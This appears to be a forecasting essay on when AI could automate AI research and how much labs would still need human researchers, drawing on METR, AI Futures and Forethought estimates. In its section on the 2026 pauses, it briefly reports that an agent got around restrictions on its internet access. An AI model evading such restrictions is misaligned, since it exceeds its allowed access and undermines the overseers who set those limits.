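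It should have surprised the AI Futures group less, because Kwa's July estimate for Anthropic had been 1.77, though he had many doubts about it. Others were just as surprised. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) Thezvi also points out that the public models alone could fit steady progress with a single jump at Mythos Preview. The case for continuing acceleration is much stronger when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

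The November forecasters used several methods to turn the new estimate into an SAR date:

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Each step in AI capability adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on the share of its research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
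| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the least convincing. The model had assigned such a large speedup a very low probability, so the runs that match it have unusual settings, and the forecasters are still trying to work out where the model went wrong. The median moves later if the runs must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May. The other methods are simpler, but most rely on one company's reports about its own progress, so their close agreement shouldn't inspire much confidence.

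In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are treating a possibility as the default outcome.

METR's estimate greatly affects the dates. It implies that Anthropic's research would be about 41% slower without AI but, like other uplift figures, it doesn't measure how much the company needs its human staff. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might limit further progress, which might have shown outsiders how scarce human judgement is.

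Even if an SAR arrived in 2027, staff might not be marginal that year. The November post describes the SAR as roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. *AI 2027*'s survey implies that a lab full of such people would be about 2.5 times as fast as a real one, so AIs that could reach that pace alone would just meet the definition. If the lab's people and AIs together had reached 5 times the human-only pace, it would still lose half its pace without its people. An SAR would probably exceed the minimum by a wide margin, but that is a prediction about AI progress, and the definition doesn't require it.

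### Compute bottlenecks

The labour exponent has much less effect on the dates. In METR's sensitivity analysis, the date of 99% automation depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and on how much better AI must get to automate more tasks. Even with a β of 0.9, the date is 2034. Slow automation alone would delay it past 2036 only if AI had to become more than 37 times as efficient to go from automating 50% of tasks to 73%.

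The labour exponent matters little there because labour and compute are both growing fast, so shifting weight between them doesn't change total growth much. In the test case, where nine in ten research staff leave, the lab loses between 21% and 55% of its research pace, depending on the exponent.

The slow-lab thought experiment from Greenblatt and Lifland also bears on the exponent. In full, it compares three labs with the same total compute:

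| Lab | Time to use the compute | Staff | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | Nobody above today's median |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | As at a future frontier lab |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All world-class |

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire output in at most a tenth of its year. AutomatedCorp should then outperform NormalCorp by a factor of at least 10, and his best guess is about 20.

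One objection is that labs may already have balanced people and chips, so that losing labour hurts a lot and adding it helps little. Similarly, a farmer would grow far less wheat with a hundredth of the water, but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. Greenblatt doubts this applies. The compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so it would be a coincidence if the number of researchers were in perfect balance with it today. He also imagines aliens whose researchers are 50 times slower than ours. By the same argument, they would wrongly conclude that speeding up to our level would help little.

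He assumes that extra people get in each other's way more as a lab grows, so he raises headcount to the power 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people but only 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. If NormalCorp lost 90% of its staff, its effective labour would fall by 80% with an exponent of 0.7 and by 50% with an exponent of 0.3. Its research pace would fall by less, since compute matters too. An exponent based on guesses about adding researchers may therefore be too low for a lab that is losing them.

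People who have worked at leading labs disagree about how much extra labour would help. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers what would happen if 30 digital copies replaced each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing as before. Most thought the main limit would be the time and compute that experiments take. Their overall estimates ranged from 2 to 20 times the current pace.

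If this 900-fold increase in labour makes research twice as fast, the labour exponent is 0.10, and if it makes research 20 times as fast, the exponent is 0.44. The test case would then slow a lab's research by 21% or 64%, a slightly wider range than METR's. The 900-fold increase includes a 30-fold increase in speed, which is usually worth more than the same increase in headcount, so the true exponents for headcount are probably lower.

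Five people from the interviewers' own network are a very small sample, and they answered in March 2024, but their disagreement is still informative. One thought that eliminating bugs from experiments would speed up experimental work by 5%, while two others said 2 to 5 times. Some thought competent researchers already choose experiments about as well as anyone could. Others expected large gains from better choices, for example because AIs could read the entire research literature. One interviewee expected three years of progress to take less than four months, but ten years to take three or four years. That would fit a scenario in which AIs quickly found the improvements that need little computing power and then had to wait for chips.

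Published estimates of how well labour can replace compute also vary widely. Whitfill and Wu's two results alone are roughly zero and 2.58. METR simplifies by using a value of 1, which gives somewhat earlier dates than the AI Futures Model's 0.87. Most of METR's other simplifications do not make the dates earlier.

A severe compute bottleneck limits how much labour, whether automated or human, can speed up research. It therefore delays the milestones and also makes the staff less important. A forecaster who expects late milestones for this reason should also think that labs need their researchers less than others believe, even today.

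A compute shortage would have an unclear overall effect on removal loss, because experiments and the AIs that do research both need compute. If export controls or a power shortage halved a lab's compute, the lab would have to run fewer experiments or fewer AIs. Cutting experiments would leave the staff with less to do, while cutting AIs would leave them with a larger share of the work.

### Research taste and retraining

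After the AC arrives, the wait for an SAR depends largely on how fast AI acquires research taste. The model includes a slope for how steeply AI taste rises with effective compute. In August, Lifland raised his estimate of this slope from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, while Halstead used 2.69 and Kokotajlo used 3. If taste rises linearly on that scale, AI needs 30% less growth in effective compute to close the same gap at a slope of 3 than at 2.1.

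A steeper slope brings the SAR closer, and it can also mean that AI has better taste by the time it masters coding. The lab would then lose less if its people left at the AC milestone. The November forecasters' filtered runs typically gave AI the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. If that is right, much of the expected gap between coding and taste may already have closed, although the agents that failed to write two good research papers are a reason for doubt.

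Once AI does all the research, progress could accelerate further or taper off. In the AI Futures Project's December model with median settings, each doubling of uplift would take 20% longer than the last if research taste were the only thing improving. In 38% of the runs, the doublings got faster instead.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how many times software doubles in capability each time cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if the number is above 1. Past data put it at roughly 1 to 4, but the estimate falls to 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stays fixed. If the first software doubling takes a month, the next two would take 19 and 12 days at a value of 3, or 41 and 55 days at 0.7. The value greatly affects the date of superintelligence but hardly affects the date when a lab can spare its staff, because AIs are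 already doing the research when these doublings begin.

Retraining is one factor that would slow such an acceleration. A better algorithm often helps only after the lab has trained a new model with it, which can take months. When AI Futures Project added training runs to its forecasting model in August, very fast takeoffs became less likely. Forethought expects retraining to delay an acceleration but not prevent it, because a lab can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the lab could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve it.

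### Which assumptions change the need for people?

The right-hand column below holds AI's abilities fixed and gives the loss in the test case.

| Assumption | Effect on the dates | Effect on the removal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the time-horizon trend | AC anywhere from 2028 to 2049 | None |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 or every 10 months | AC in May 2028 or early 2030 | None |
| How quickly ideas get harder to find | Among the largest in METR's model | None |
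| Time needed for retraining | Delays milestones after the AC | None |
| Labour exponent of 0.1 or 0.35 | Modest in METR's model | 21% or 55% |
| AIs produce nothing, or half as much as the staff, on the hardest tasks | Not estimated | 37% or 17%, at an exponent of 0.2 |
| Research taste is an average, or the best researcher sets it | Not estimated | Up to 29%, or about half, at the AC |

Two forecasters could therefore agree that the AC will arrive in 2028 but disagree about whether a lab could then let its researchers go. Most of the published debate is about assumptions in the upper half of the table. Those assumptions still matter for any particular year, because if AI improves more slowly, a lab in 2028 will have weaker AIs and will probably need its people more.

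### Did the pauses of 2026 slow anything down?

AI Futures Project's dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which didn't quite happen in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and it held back its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and it reportedly shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

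These interruptions were short. thezvi noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released the next version, Astra 6.2, by late November. METR still found Anthropic moving at about twice its historical rate. Even if every lab had stopped all research for two months, the AC would have arrived two months later, a smaller shift than the one from changing the required uplift from 20 to 32. So the pauses hardly affect the forecasts, unless they were the start of something longer.

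None of the dates for the AC or SAR allows for a binding agreement on the pace of AI development, which could delay every milestone by years. Thezvi's *AI #197* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published a second essay on pacing AI development, with proposals for legislation, and that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded outside evaluators. OpenAI has also proposed that labs track how well their models predict text after pretraining, as a public measure of progress.

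OpenAI's September pause covered any use of the most capable models with tools, so the company's own researchers presumably lost their best agents. If OpenAI had published its research pace before and during the pause, outsiders would have learned roughly how much its research slows without its strongest AIs. They still would not have learned how much it slows without its human staff.

Rules on the pace of AI development could make human researchers necessary even if AIs could do all their work. If a law required a human researcher to approve every large training run, a lab that lost all its researchers would have to stop training large models.
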